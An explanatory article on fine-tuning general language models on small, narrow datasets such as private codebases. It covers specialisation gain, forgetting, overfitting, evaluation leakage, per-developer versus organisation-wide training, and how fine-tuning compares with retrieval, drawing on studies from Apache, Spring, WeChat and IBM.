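# Fine-tuning a general model on a small, narrow dataset: gains, losses and the effect of dataset size

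## What fine-tuning on narrow data does and how its effects are measured

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a new dataset, usually one far smaller than its original training data. Developers and companies use it to adapt a general model to their own material, such as one programmer's code or a firm's repositories. Private code is a common case because it uses unpublished internal libraries and house conventions that a general model has had no chance to learn. Training on such code usually makes the model better at it but can make the model worse at other things, and both effects depend on how much data there is.

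The base model is the general model before fine-tuning. The slice is the narrow kind of data, including future examples as well as those already collected, because a company, for example, wants help with the code its staff will write next month. The wider distribution is everything else the base model could handle.

### Training by next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine those probabilities) using a very large and varied body of text. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, leading models have upwards of a trillion weights and are trained on tens of trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning datasets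 are far smaller. In *RAG or Fine-tuning?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) adapted several models to the C++ code of Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat. Their training set held 401 million tokens, which is large for fine-tuning, but one of the model families they adapted had already been trained on 5.5 trillion, nearly 14,000 times as many.

Both phases normally lower the same quantity, the next-token loss. For each token in the training text, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average penalty. Suppose a line of code continues with the tokens "user", "." and "getId", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The penalties are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, so the loss is 0.77. If this codebase usually has "getId" at such a point and fine-tuning raises its probability from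 0.25 to 0.5, the loss drops to 0.54. The penalty is zero when the true token has a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss.

At each step of training, the program takes a batch of examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss on that batch (the gradient), and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets how far the weights move. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) write in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* that training may not reach its best point in a reasonable time if the rate is too low, and that the model moves away from what it learned in pretraining if the rate is too high. An epoch is one complete pass through the fine-tuning dataset. Wang and colleagues used batches of 32 blocks,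 each 4,096 tokens long, so one epoch over their 401 million tokens takes roughly 3,060 steps.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning lets every weight in the model change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer weights. Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W, and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + BA in place of W. (In practice, a constant also scales BA.) If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is a small number that the user chooses. Only A and B change during training. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and training begins from exactly the base model. After training, the user can add BA into W, and the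 adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

A and B contain far fewer weights than the full matrix. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, has layers 12,288 numbers wide, so a square matrix of that width contains 150,994,944 weights. At rank 16, A and B together contain 393,216 weights (196,608 each), or 1/384 of the number in the full matrix. In *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025) used rank 16 on Code Llama, a code model with 7 billion weights, and trained about 40 million weights.

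In Thinking Machines' experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded what the added matrices could hold. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so comparing the two at the same rate puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. Models trained by the two methods can also differ even when their loss on the narrow data is equal. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the methods leave weight matrices with very different structure, which is a reason to test both kinds of model on other data too.

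### Two places to test, four effects to look for

Tests on the slice use held-out examples, which are kept out of the training data. Tests on the wider distribution use standard benchmarks or general text like that used in pretraining. These tests, together with the loss on the training examples, are enough to define three of the four effects.

Specialisation gain is how much better the fine-tuned model does than the base model on held-out slice examples. Forgetting is how much worse it does than the base model on the wider distribution. Overfitting occurs when, as training continues, the loss on the training examples keeps falling while the loss on held-out slice examples rises. A gap between the two losses does not by itself show overfitting, since most models do somewhat better on text they have trained on.

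These effects can come apart. The losses below are invented, and lower is better.

| Model | Training examples | Held-out slice | General text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Run A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 2.30 |
| Run B, epoch 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 2.03 |
| Run B, epoch 20 | 0.15 | 1.10 | 2.05 |

Run A gained 0.25 on the slice and lost 0.30 on general text, so it both specialised and forgot. Tested only on the slice, it would look like a plain success. Run B had the same gain after two epochs but then overfitted. By epoch 20 it had nearly memorised its training examples and its held-out loss had risen from 0.95 to 1.10, though it had forgotten very little. It was still better on the slice than the base model, so a before-and-after comparison would show a gain of 0.10, but not that stopping after two epochs would have given 0.25.

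Both patterns occur in practice. Wang and colleagues' models improved on Tencent's code but got worse at general programming problems. Bethune and colleagues' models overfitted with little forgetting when 1% of the training mix was pretraining text.

Style drift, the fourth effect, is a change in the form of a model's outputs, such as their length, layout, naming conventions or tone. Comparing the base and fine-tuned models' answers to the same prompts shows whether the fine-tuned model's answers look more like the fine-tuning data. On the kind of task the data covers, that is often the goal. Drift becomes a problem when, for example, a model tuned on a codebase with a licence notice at the top of every file starts putting that notice into unrelated scripts. Accuracy scores can miss this, because a correct answer in the wrong format may still count as correct. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling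 Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, scores a fine-tuned model against the base model's own predictions instead of the true next token. This kind of measure detects changes in style but cannot distinguish them from changes in substance.

### What "dataset size" counts

Researchers use "dataset size" to mean at least three things: the number of different examples, the number of different tokens, and the number of training steps (equivalent, at a fixed batch size, to the number of tokens processed, including repeats).

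The number of examples is a poor measure for comparing dataset sizes because the amount of data in each example varies so much. Wang and colleagues' 120,000 training examples are whole C++ files, averaging over 3,300 tokens each. Each of Giagnorio and colleagues' examples is a Java method with the end of a newly added line, or of a short block of lines, blanked out for the model to fill in. The blank averages 11 tokens in their data from Apache, an open-source organisation, and one method can supply several examples.

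When training repeats the data, the number of training steps can change independently of the number of unique tokens. Bethune and colleagues varied the fine-tuning set from 300,000 to 30 million unique tokens but trained every model for 12,000 steps. Their smaller models processed 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, or about 393 million tokens in a full run. With no pretraining text mixed in, that is about 1,300 passes through the smallest dataset and 13 through the largest. In Kalajdzievski's experiments, every step used new examples, so training on 6,400 examples at 32 per step took 200 steps. The amount of data and the amount of training increased together, so the design cannot show which of them caused any forgetting.

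Fixing the number of training steps does not fully separate the effect of dataset size from the effect of training length. Researchers normally keep the version of the model with the lowest held-out loss, which tends to come later in the run when the dataset is larger. The model trained on the larger dataset has then seen more varied material and also moved further from the base model. A claim such as "more data causes more forgetting" is therefore incomplete without the number of steps each model was trained for.

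### Scores for generated code

Loss can be measured on any text, but developers care about the code a model writes. Exact match is the share of completions identical to what the developer wrote. Giagnorio and colleagues call it a lower bound, because code that does the same job but is written differently counts as wrong.

Edit similarity gives partial credit for completions that are close to the correct text. It is based on the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. If the developer wrote "return user_id;" and the model produced "return userId;", the distance is two. A common way to scale the distance is to divide it by the length of the longer string, here 15 characters, and subtract the result from one, which gives a similarity of 0.87. Exact match gives zero. Neither score measures whether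 the completion works. If no variable called "userId" exists, the program fails despite the high similarity.

Researchers can test whole programs by running them. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) released HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each (small checks that a function returns the right result). A solution counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem. The pass@1 score is the share of problems solved at the first attempt. To reduce the role of luck, Chen and colleagues drew 200 solutions per problem, used the fraction that passed to estimate the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and averaged over the problems. They also found that wrong programs often had more text in common with the reference solution than correct programs did, by a standard measure of overlap.

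Code can pass a benchmark's tests and still be wrong, because the tests may miss errors. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes a version of HumanEval with 80 times as many test cases, on which pass@1 fell by up to 19.3%. A plus sign after a benchmark's name usually marks results on a stricter version like this.

Studies of code often measure the gain and the loss in different units. Wang and colleagues, for example, report exact match on Tencent's code and pass@1 on general Python problems. A ten-point gain in exact match does not cancel a ten-point loss in pass@1, and whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the model is for.

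### Keeping the test examples unseen

Every measure of specialisation gain depends on the held-out examples being new to the model, which is hard to ensure with code. Programmers copy files between projects, and neighbouring lines of a function help predict each other. If a researcher shuffles individual lines and puts a random tenth in the test set, the training set will contain the surroundings of almost every test line, and memorisation will be mistaken for learning. Keeping all lines of a file in the same set removes the most obvious leak. Duplicate files need separate treatment. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, kept only one file from each cluster of near-copies.

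Splitting data by whole file can still leak information between the training and test sets, because developers change several files at once. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) varied only the split, using the same model and body of code throughout. The model predicted which lines would be removed soonest, scored so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.83 when he split by file, about 0.75 when he kept together all lines added in the same commit (a batch of changes saved together), and 0.72 when he trained on the past and tested on the future. The drop may differ in size for code completion, but the leak happens the same way, through related lines ending up in both sets.

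Splitting the data by date prevents most leakage from the training data to the test data, and it matches how people use a fine-tuned model. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization*, trained models to write comments for Java methods. On the same test examples and with training sets of equal size, one model's exact-match score was 52.3% after training on code from a random mixture of dates and 44.2% after training only on earlier code.

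A stricter option is to hold out entire projects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026) found that keeping related repositories on one side of the split cut a standard accuracy score by 16 to 28% compared with random splitting. This is the right test for a tool meant for unfamiliar projects, but not for a model specialised to a codebase its users will keep working in. On another shared test set, Nie and colleagues found that the same type of model scored 45.8% after training on earlier code that included the test projects, and 1.7% after training on other projects alone.

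The two main code studies split their training and test data differently. Giagnorio and colleagues split by date, testing on each developer's 500 most recent completions and removing duplicates from the training data. Wang and colleagues removed duplicate files and split at random by whole file, so their models may have trained on code written alongside, or after, the test code. The base models were not trained on Tencent's private repositories, so any leak would raise only the fine-tuned scores and make the measured gain somewhat larger than a developer would see on code written later.

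## Specialisation gain: one developer's code against a whole organisation's

A code model for one programmer can train on that programmer's own past code or on their whole organisation's code. The programmer's own code is the closest match to what they will write next, but the organisation has far more code. Giagnorio and colleagues compared the two approaches for 136 developers at Apache and at Spring, which develops a popular Java framework. They also ran controls to separate the benefit of more relevant code from the benefit of more code.

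### The Apache and Spring comparison

The study used three models. Two were versions of T5, a Google design that fills gaps in text, with 60 million and 750 million weights. The researchers trained both on more than 2,000 open-source projects, excluding everything from Apache and Spring, and used the results as base models. The third base model was the 7-billion-weight Code Llama, as released by Meta.

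The researchers then trained each model further, either on one developer's earlier code or on code from across the organisation, and tested it on that developer's latest 500 completions. Each completion therefore accounts for 0.2 percentage points of the exact-match score.

Fine-tuning on one developer's code and fine-tuning on the whole organisation's code both usually helped, and the organisation's code helped more. This held at Apache and Spring, and for all three model sizes. For a few developers, the fine-tuned model was worse at their code than the base model.

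### Is it the specific code or just more code?

Training on a developer's code might raise a model's score only because the model gets more practice with Java, rather than because the code is that developer's own. The organisation's data might produce a higher score than the developer's only because there is so much more of it. The study therefore included two size controls. In one, the researchers cut the organisation's data down to the amount the developer had. In the other, they used generic code from elsewhere, in the same amount as the organisation's full dataset.

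The results for one Apache developer, number 7, show how the argument works.

| Further training | Exact match | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.8% | 144 |
| Generic code, in the organisation's full amount | 46.4% | 232 |
| Organisation's code, cut to the developer's amount | 51.8% | 259 |
| Developer 7's own code | 60.0% | 300 |
| Organisation's code, full amount | 70.0% | 350 |

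Fine-tuning on Apache's code raised the score by 41.2 points. The same amount of generic code raised it by 17.6 points, even though the base model had already trained on thousands of projects. Only the remaining 23.6 points, rather than the full before-and-after gain, therefore depend on the code having come from Apache.

The model fine-tuned on Developer 7's own code scored 13.6 points higher than the one fine-tuned on the generic code, even though Developer 7's dataset was smaller, so the amount of data cannot explain the gain. The model fine-tuned on the reduced Apache dataset also outscored the one fine-tuned on the much larger generic dataset, by 5.4 points.

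Training on the developer's own code beat training on the same amount of the organisation's code by 8.2 points. Something about this developer's work, such as the projects they contribute to or the way they write code, was therefore useful beyond what Apache programmers have in common. But going from the reduced Apache dataset to the full one added 18.2 points, more than twice as much. The full dataset gave the better result because it contained enough of the colleagues' code, and that code was similar enough to the developer's own.

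That last step depends on the organisation. Apache has a great deal of code, much of it in Java. In a three-person firm, colleagues' code may be too scarce to make up the gap, and for the one person who maintains the payment system while everyone else builds the website, it may be too different. A company's training set can include the developer's own code, so the choice is between training on that code alone and adding everyone else's.

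### A developer whose own code made things worse

Developer 5 is the counterexample, because training on this person's own code lowered exact match from 21.4% to 18.6% (from 107 correct completions to 93).

A drop of 14 completions could be chance. McNemar's test, the standard way to compare two models on the same examples, counts only the examples that one model got right and the other got wrong. Losing 14 completions and gaining none would be clear evidence of harm, but losing 60 and gaining 46 would give the same net change and could easily be luck. By the usual 5% standard, a net loss of 14 is convincing only if the two models differed on fewer than about 50 of the 500 examples. Developer 7's results are stronger evidence. The personal code led the equal-sized Apache dataset by 41 completions, which would pass the same test unless the models differed on nearly 440 examples. The reduced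 Apache dataset's 27-completion lead over the generic one is less certain, because it would pass only if the models differed on fewer than about 190.

Even if developer 5's true change was zero, the personal data failed to help. This can happen when a developer moves to a new project or starts using a new library, because the training examples come from their past work and the test examples from their most recent work. Training on the organisation's code reduces this risk somewhat, since colleagues may have been working on the new project for years. A company that builds a model per developer should therefore test each model on that developer's recent code, and keep the base model for anyone whose personal model does not help.

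These losses are on the slice itself. The study tested only on the developers' own code, so it did not measure forgetting.

### Shared names and repeated code

Completing a line of private code depends in large part on using the right names. A general model can predict that the next step is a call to fetch a customer record, but not that this codebase names the function "loadClientDossier". One occurrence in the training data may be enough to make that name a candidate. Giagnorio and colleagues examined whether this vocabulary shared between training and test code explained their results.

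Two projects tend to have little vocabulary in common. An earlier study, *Exploring and Evaluating Personalized Models for Code Generation* (Zlotchevski, Drain and colleagues, 2022), listed the distinct words in each of 930 Java projects from GitHub, after removing comments and Java's own keywords. For a typical pair, only 13% of one project's words appeared in the other. This somewhat overstates what a general model lacks, because such a model trains on thousands of projects, whose combined vocabulary is much larger than any single project's. Even so, the model is unlikely to suggest a name that is common somewhere on GitHub without some evidence that the current project uses it.

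They then personalised a model with 406 million weights to each of 20 projects, using between 651 and 2,842 pairs of Java methods and unit tests per project. The base model had already learned from other projects to write a unit test for a given method. After personalisation, the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with the developer's version on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 16.1 to 38.4, and it rose for every project. The names in the generated tests also became more like the developers' own.

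The personalised models learned how each project structures its tests as well as which names it uses. When Zlotchevski and colleagues replaced all the names with placeholders, so that only the structure of the test had to match, the base model's first attempt was right about 3% of the time and the personalised models' first attempts were right 13 to 14% of the time. Perfect matches, names included, rose from under 1% with the base model to between 4 and 6% with the personalised models.

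The gain barely depended on how many of the model's weights the researchers trained. Training only the last block of layers, 17 million weights or 4.2% of the total, gave a BLEU score of 37.8. The experiment had no equivalent of the Apache size controls, so it is unclear how much the model would have gained from further training on other projects' tests. It also used cross-validation, testing the model on each quarter of a project's data in turn after training it on the other three. Some training examples were therefore newer than the tests the model had to write, which probably inflated the results.

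Boilerplate, code that programmers repeat with small changes, is another source of gain. Java has plenty of it, such as methods that return a field or compare two objects, and the same few lines to open a connection or log an error. Removing exact duplicates from the training data leaves these near-repeats in place. Developers will see a large improvement if their recent work resembles last year's but little if they are writing something new, which may partly explain why the results for developers 7 and 5 differed so much.

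Programmers want boilerplate completed because it saves typing, but whether it should count as a real gain depends on what the score is for. Exact match gives a repeated logging line the same weight as a line that took ten minutes' thought, so a 30-point rise does not mean that the model is 30 points better at the hard parts of a programmer's job.

### When most of the gain is format

Specialisation gain is harder to apply to the Code Llama results. On developer 1's test set, the model scored 8.8% as released and 72.4% after training on developer 1's code. By the definition used so far, that is a specialisation gain of 63.6 points, which would be extraordinarily large.

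Giagnorio and colleagues then trained the released model on 10,000 examples unrelated to developer 1, to teach it the answer format the test required. It scored 62.6%. Training without any of the developer's code therefore produced 53.8 points of the 63.6-point gain, or about 85%, and the developer's code accounts for the other 9.8 points.

Exact match makes this possible because an answer must end in exactly the right place to score. If the developer wrote "return total;" and the model outputs "return total;" followed by a closing bracket and the start of another method, it scores zero despite predicting the right code. A few thousand examples of any kind are enough to teach a model to fill the gap and stop. The T5 models had learned this before the experiment, because their training on other projects used the same task, so their base scores give a fairer starting point.

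The same problem occurs with newer models. In *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language*, Kier, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) studied Pharo, a programming language with about 2,000 public repositories on GitHub, compared with roughly 26 million for Python. They trained five small models on 387,159 Pharo methods. Four were different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, and the fifth was Mellum, a code-completion model from the software company JetBrains. They tested the models on completions taken from real projects, using ChrF, which scores overlap in short runs of characters from 0 to 100. The largest Qwen model, with 7 billion weights, improved from 26.8 to 60.1, while Mellum, with 4 billion, improved only from 52.6 to 57.0.

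Much of the gap probably reflects how the base models tended to keep generating text after the completion should have ended, rather than Qwen starting out much worse at Pharo. When Kier and colleagues trimmed the surplus text, the fine-tuned models still led the base models, but by less. On a different benchmark, which ran the completed code against tests, Qwen did better than Mellum before either was fine-tuned.

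Learning one format can also make a model worse at another, even in the same language and on the same problems. Kier and colleagues trained in two stages. In the first stage, most examples were missing a complete syntactic unit, such as an expression in brackets. In the second, most had a gap that ran from a random point to the end of the statement, which is closer to what happens when a programmer pauses mid-line. The figures below are the shares of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's completions that passed the tests on a Pharo translation of HumanEval.

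| Model | Whole unit missing | Gap from a random point |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.1% | 45.2% |
| After the first stage | 89.1% | 27.7% |
| After the second stage | 89.0% | 52.8% |

The first stage added 18 points on one kind of gap but lost nearly 18 on the other, where the gap runs to the end of the statement. The model had probably learned to fill in one complete unit and stop, which leaves these gaps unfinished. It is unlikely to have forgotten any Pharo. On the same gaps, the second stage scored 25 points higher than the first, but only 7.5 points higher than the base model.

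The format gain is still useful. A completion tool that does not stop in the right place is of little use in an editor, and trimming its output afterwards takes time and sometimes goes wrong. But almost any data with the right layout produces this gain, so a company does not need its own code to get it. To measure what its own code adds, the company has to compare the specialised model with the same base model trained on other code in the same format. By that measure, developer 1's gain was 9.8 points, and developer 7's gain from the full Apache dataset was 23.6 points.

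### Specific data for coding agents

Many programmers no longer want a model mainly for code completion. Coding agents take a written description of a problem, search the repository, edit files and run commands until they have a fix. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) tested whether specific data also helps coding agents, using Qwen 3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights.

The training examples were records of a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, working on a codebase, including the files it opened, its reasoning and its edits. The records covered three Python projects: Django (for building websites), SymPy (for algebra) and Sphinx (for documentation). The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public projects in which a fix counts only if the project's own tests pass. It includes 231 problems from Django and 75 from SymPy. The comparison model trained on similar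 records from 121 other codebases, so it learned the same tools and layout, which removes most of the format problem.

| Training records | Django problems solved | SymPy problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from other codebases | 45.6% | 48.9% |
| 8,000 from the tested project | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| 4,000 from Django and 4,000 from SymPy | 50.1% | 46.2% |

On Django, training on the specific data scored 6.6 points higher with fewer examples. Shen and colleagues also varied the mixture. The model reached GLM-4.5-Air's 51.2% on Django with about 8,000 Django examples, but fell short of it even with 16,000 examples of general data alone. A statistical test with the total held at 1,500 examples supports the same ordering. Developer 7's equal-sized comparison showed the same pattern in a very different kind of task. Splitting a fixed number of examples between two projects slightly lowered the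 score on each, as one would expect if focus matters when the amount of data is fixed.

The evidence for SymPy is weaker. The lead was only 2.2 points, or fewer than two of the 75 problems, and it depended on how the researchers filtered the data. They tried three ways of filtering for each project, and the table reports the one that scored best on the test problems themselves. Without any filter, the Django model solved 49.9% and still led the general model, but the SymPy model solved 46.7% and fell behind it.

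The specialised model may also have been trained on fixes for some of the test problems, a leak that splitting the data by date would prevent. The researchers wrote their training tasks without reference to the test problems, but they took each project's code at five points spread over the years the problems cover. A later version of Django normally contains the fix for an earlier bug. The general model did not have this advantage, and it is unclear how much it contributed to the specialised model's gain.

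These results come from public projects, which were probably in the base model's pretraining data. A model should have more to learn from private code. *RAG or Fine-tuning?* found gains on Tencent's repositories, and *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on two large private repositories outperformed off-the-shelf ones.

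Stronger base models appear to gain less from fine-tuning, at least on the same test. When gaps started at a random point, Kier and colleagues' two smaller Qwen models gained 20 and 37 points over their base versions, while the two larger ones gained a little over 7 each. Part of that difference again comes from learning the format, since the weakest base models had the most to learn about how to fill a gap.

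### Matching a larger model, and what it costs

A company paying to run a model may find it more useful to compare a specialised model with a larger general one. Giagnorio and colleagues found that a model trained on the organisation's code completed that code as well as a general model about ten times its size. A smaller model needs a cheaper graphics processor and answers faster. These savings recur with every completion, whereas the company pays for training once per version of the model.

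Newer comparisons mostly agree, within limits. On gaps starting at a random point, Kier and colleagues' specialised 7-billion-weight model passed the tests 52.8% of the time, compared with 45.1% for Qwen3 Coder, which has 480 billion weights, and 51.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both large models did better when a whole syntactic unit was missing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also clearly ahead on completions from real projects, though its training data may have included some of that code. The two large models date from 2025, and such results go out of date quickly because general models keep improving, while a specialised model stays the same until someone retrains it.

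Shen and colleagues' Django model scored 52.2%, effectively tied with the 51.2% of GLM-4.5-Air, the 110-billion-weight model that supplied its training records. The researchers had little confidence that their model matched its teacher, because the difference between the two scores was small compared with the variation between runs.

In all these comparisons, the small model is evaluated only on the kind of code it was specialised for. Zlotchevski and colleagues tested each personalised model on its own project, Kier and colleagues tested only on Pharo, and Shen and colleagues report the Django model's results only on Django. A company that replaces a large general model with a small specialised one risks worse results on everything else its staff use the model for, and it cannot estimate that risk from these studies.

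Training is fairly cheap. Shen and colleagues put the cost of specialising to one repository at about $1,300, including generating the 8,000 records. Kier and colleagues found that training took much less effort than writing tools to collect and parse Pharo code and building benchmarks to tell whether the models had improved. Most of the tooling and benchmark work can be reused when a better base model comes out.

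Keeping a separate model for each developer requires more storage and maintenance. With full fine-tuning, each developer needs a complete copy of the model. For a model the size of Code Llama, at two bytes per weight, that is about 14 gigabytes each, or 1.9 terabytes for 136 people. LoRA reduces this to about 80 megabytes each, or 11 gigabytes in all, so storage need not be a problem. But someone still has to retrain and check 136 models as the code changes, and catch cases like developer 5. A single model trained on the organisation's code avoids most of that work, and it usually performed better in the Apache and Spring study.

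## Fine-tuning on a company's codebase compared with retrieving from it

Fine-tuning a model on a codebase stores what the model learns in its weights. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged and uses a search tool to find relevant passages in the codebase and add them to the prompt each time a programmer needs a completion. A fine-tuned model can use an internal function called "loadClientDossier" only if it learned the name during training, while a model with retrieval can copy the name from a passage the search found.

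Retrieval can therefore provide some of what made private training data useful to the Apache and Spring developers, especially names. The model still relies on its weights to read the retrieved code, judge which parts apply, decide where the completion should end, and follow any habits of the codebase that the search does not find. For a company that can search its code, the useful measure of fine-tuning is how much better a fine-tuned model performs than the base model when both are given the same retrieved passages.

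Larger models still need private code, but they benefit more from having it in the prompt. *A Deep Dive into Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Code Completion* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 open models on 100 functions from WeChat's code. It scored them with CodeBLEU, which compares the wording and structure of a completion with the developer's version, on a scale of 0 to 100. Without retrieval, a model with 7 billion weights scored 33.0 and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, scored 35.2. With similar functions in the prompt, they scored 49.0 and 60.3.

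### Six models on WeChat's code

Wang and colleagues compared fine-tuning and retrieval on C++ code from the Tencent division that runs WeChat. They used the same 120,000 files, containing 401 million tokens, for both training and retrieval. They then tested the models on 50,000 lines from 20,000 other files, giving them the 20 lines before each test line and having them write that line. The models were four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, and two of DeepSeek-Coder, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion.

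For retrieval, they split the files into 914,667 pieces, mostly single functions and classes, and put the five pieces most similar to the unfinished code at the top of the prompt. One way they found these pieces was BM25, a standard keyword method that adds up a score for every word a piece shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. In Yang and colleagues' version, a word that occurs in n of N pieces has a weight of ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), before adjustment for the length of the piece and how often the word appears in it. In a collection of this size, an internal function name found in nine pieces would have a weight of 11.5, compared with 0.7 for a word found in 300,000 pieces.

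The alternative was an embedding model, which turns each piece of code into a list of numbers so that code with a similar meaning should have similar numbers. The table gives the six models' average exact match with BM25 and with three of the embedding models.

| Code added to the prompt | Base models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 44.2% |
| Found with UniXcoder | 41.6% | 52.1% |
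| Found with CodeT5 | 42.3% | 52.1% |
| Found with CoCoSoDa | 49.2% | 56.5% |
| Found with BM25 | 53.8% | 57.4% |

Fine-tuning alone added 19.4 points, and BM25 retrieval alone added 29.0. Fine-tuning added only 3.7 points on top of BM25. The smallest model with BM25 (52.5%) beat the largest fine-tuned model without it (50.5%).

However, the ranking depended on the search method. Fine-tuning beat retrieval when the search used UniXcoder or CodeT5, and a fourth embedding model, CodeBERT, was no better than choosing five pieces at random. Examples of similar code were also far more useful than the definitions of functions called in the unfinished code, which raised exact match by only 2.2 points.

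One test case needed a line that sets a configuration file. The base model wrote a plausible but wrong call, "Read(conf)". The fine-tuned model correctly used the internal method "SetFileIfUnset". The base model with BM25 also used it, after BM25 retrieved another class that does the same thing.

Retrieval's lead was smaller on edit similarity, which gives credit for near misses, than on exact match. BM25 averaged 74.4 and fine-tuning 73.5, and both DeepSeek models did better with fine-tuning. Since a perfect line scores 100, these averages imply that the fine-tuned models' wrong lines were about 52% similar to the right answer, compared with 45% for BM25. Copying retrieved code would produce this pattern, because retrieval gives a perfect line when the search finds a close match and helps much less when it does not.

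### More files, and the cost of each method

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30,000, 60,000 and 90,000 files, using the three smallest Qwen models. With 30,000 files, fine-tuning raised exact match by 65% relative to the base models, which was roughly three-quarters of its gain with all 120,000 files. BM25 raised exact match by 78%, about three-fifths of its gain with the full set. Going from 90,000 to 120,000 files added 0.35 points for fine-tuning and 2.26 for BM25.

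A likely reason is that a search can use a single relevant example, so each extra file is another chance of finding one. Training mostly picks up recurring patterns, and 30,000 files may already have contained most of them. However, the researchers list only one learning rate, and the fine-tuned models might have kept improving for longer at another.

Fine-tuning takes longer to set up than retrieval. On a server with eight A100 GPUs, training took from 3.5 hours for the smallest model to 41.4 hours for the larger DeepSeek model. Building the BM25 index took two minutes, and the embedding indexes took one to two hours. When the code changes, a company can rebuild an index the same day, while a fine-tuned model will keep suggesting deleted functions until someone retrains it.

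Retrieval takes more computation per request than fine-tuning. Adding five retrieved pieces of code lengthened the average prompt from 246 tokens to about 2,500, and the server's speed fell from 4,031 tokens per second to 874. The search itself took 11 milliseconds with BM25 and up to 116 with an embedding model. A fine-tuned model without retrieval runs at the base model's speed, which matters for a tool that offers a suggestion every time a programmer pauses.

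### What the WeChat models lost

Fine-tuning on WeChat's code made the models worse at general programming. Their average score on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, fell from 44.7% to 34.0%. The four Qwen models lost an average of 14.5 percentage points, and the two DeepSeek models lost 3.4. The Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights went from solving 76 problems to 36, while the smaller DeepSeek model went from 51 to 48.

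Other skills declined much less. The average score for predicting a short program's output fell from 36.6% to 34.3%, and the average for working out the input from the output fell from 28.7% to 27.1%. Translation between Java and C# got slightly worse in one direction and slightly better in the other. Wang and colleagues also tested the models on MBPP, another set of Python problems, but those results contain an error. The scores printed for the fine-tuned 7-billion-weight model are identical to those for the 0.5-billion-weight one, and the printed average does not match the individual scores.

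Retrieval causes no such loss, because the weights do not change. For a company that already uses BM25, fine-tuning would therefore have raised exact match on its own code by 3.7 points and lowered the HumanEval score by 10.8 points. That loss may be acceptable for a tool that only completes lines of WeChat code, but it outweighs the gain for an assistant that also has to write new programs.

### The opposite result at IBM

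In *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*, researchers at IBM found that fine-tuning beat retrieval on two private repositories. One is 13 million lines of C and C++ for a database system, and the other is 1.3 million lines of Java for managing buildings and equipment. The researchers customised two 8-billion-weight models, IBM's Granite and Meta's Llama 3.1.

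The researchers divided the code into "semantic scopes", units that belong together, such as the arguments of a function call or the body of a loop. Each training example paired a scope with the code before it and ended with an end-of-text marker. For retrieval, the tool searched the same pairs for preceding code that resembled the unfinished code, then added the scopes that had followed it to the prompt.

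The researchers scored each output by its Levenshtein distance from the developer's code, which is the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, so lower is better. They measured the distance for the full output and for the output cut off wherever the distance was lowest. The table shows the second measurement for Granite.

| Code to complete | C/C++: base | C/C++: retrieval | C/C++: fine-tuned | Java: base | Java: retrieval | Java: fine-tuned |
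|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function-call arguments | 84 | 82 | 42 | 40 | 37 | 21 |
| Logging calls | 347 | 170 | 129 | 40 | 39 | 29 |
| Function bodies | 404 | 338 | 321 | 343 | 226 | 224 |
| "For" loop bodies | 284 | 301 | 238 | 142 | 146 | 153 |
| "If" bodies | 188 | 194 | 229 | 132 | – | 144 |
| "Else" bodies | 186 | 171 | 189 | 60 | 58 | 78 |

The missing figure is one that the paper prints identically in two rows, probably by mistake.

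Fine-tuning was clearly better than retrieval for function calls and logging, where the code follows a consistent pattern. It was no better for "else" bodies, and for "if" bodies it was worse than the unmodified model in both repositories. Weighted by the number of tests of each kind, the C and C++ results average about 201 edits for the base model, 157 with retrieval and 128 after fine-tuning.

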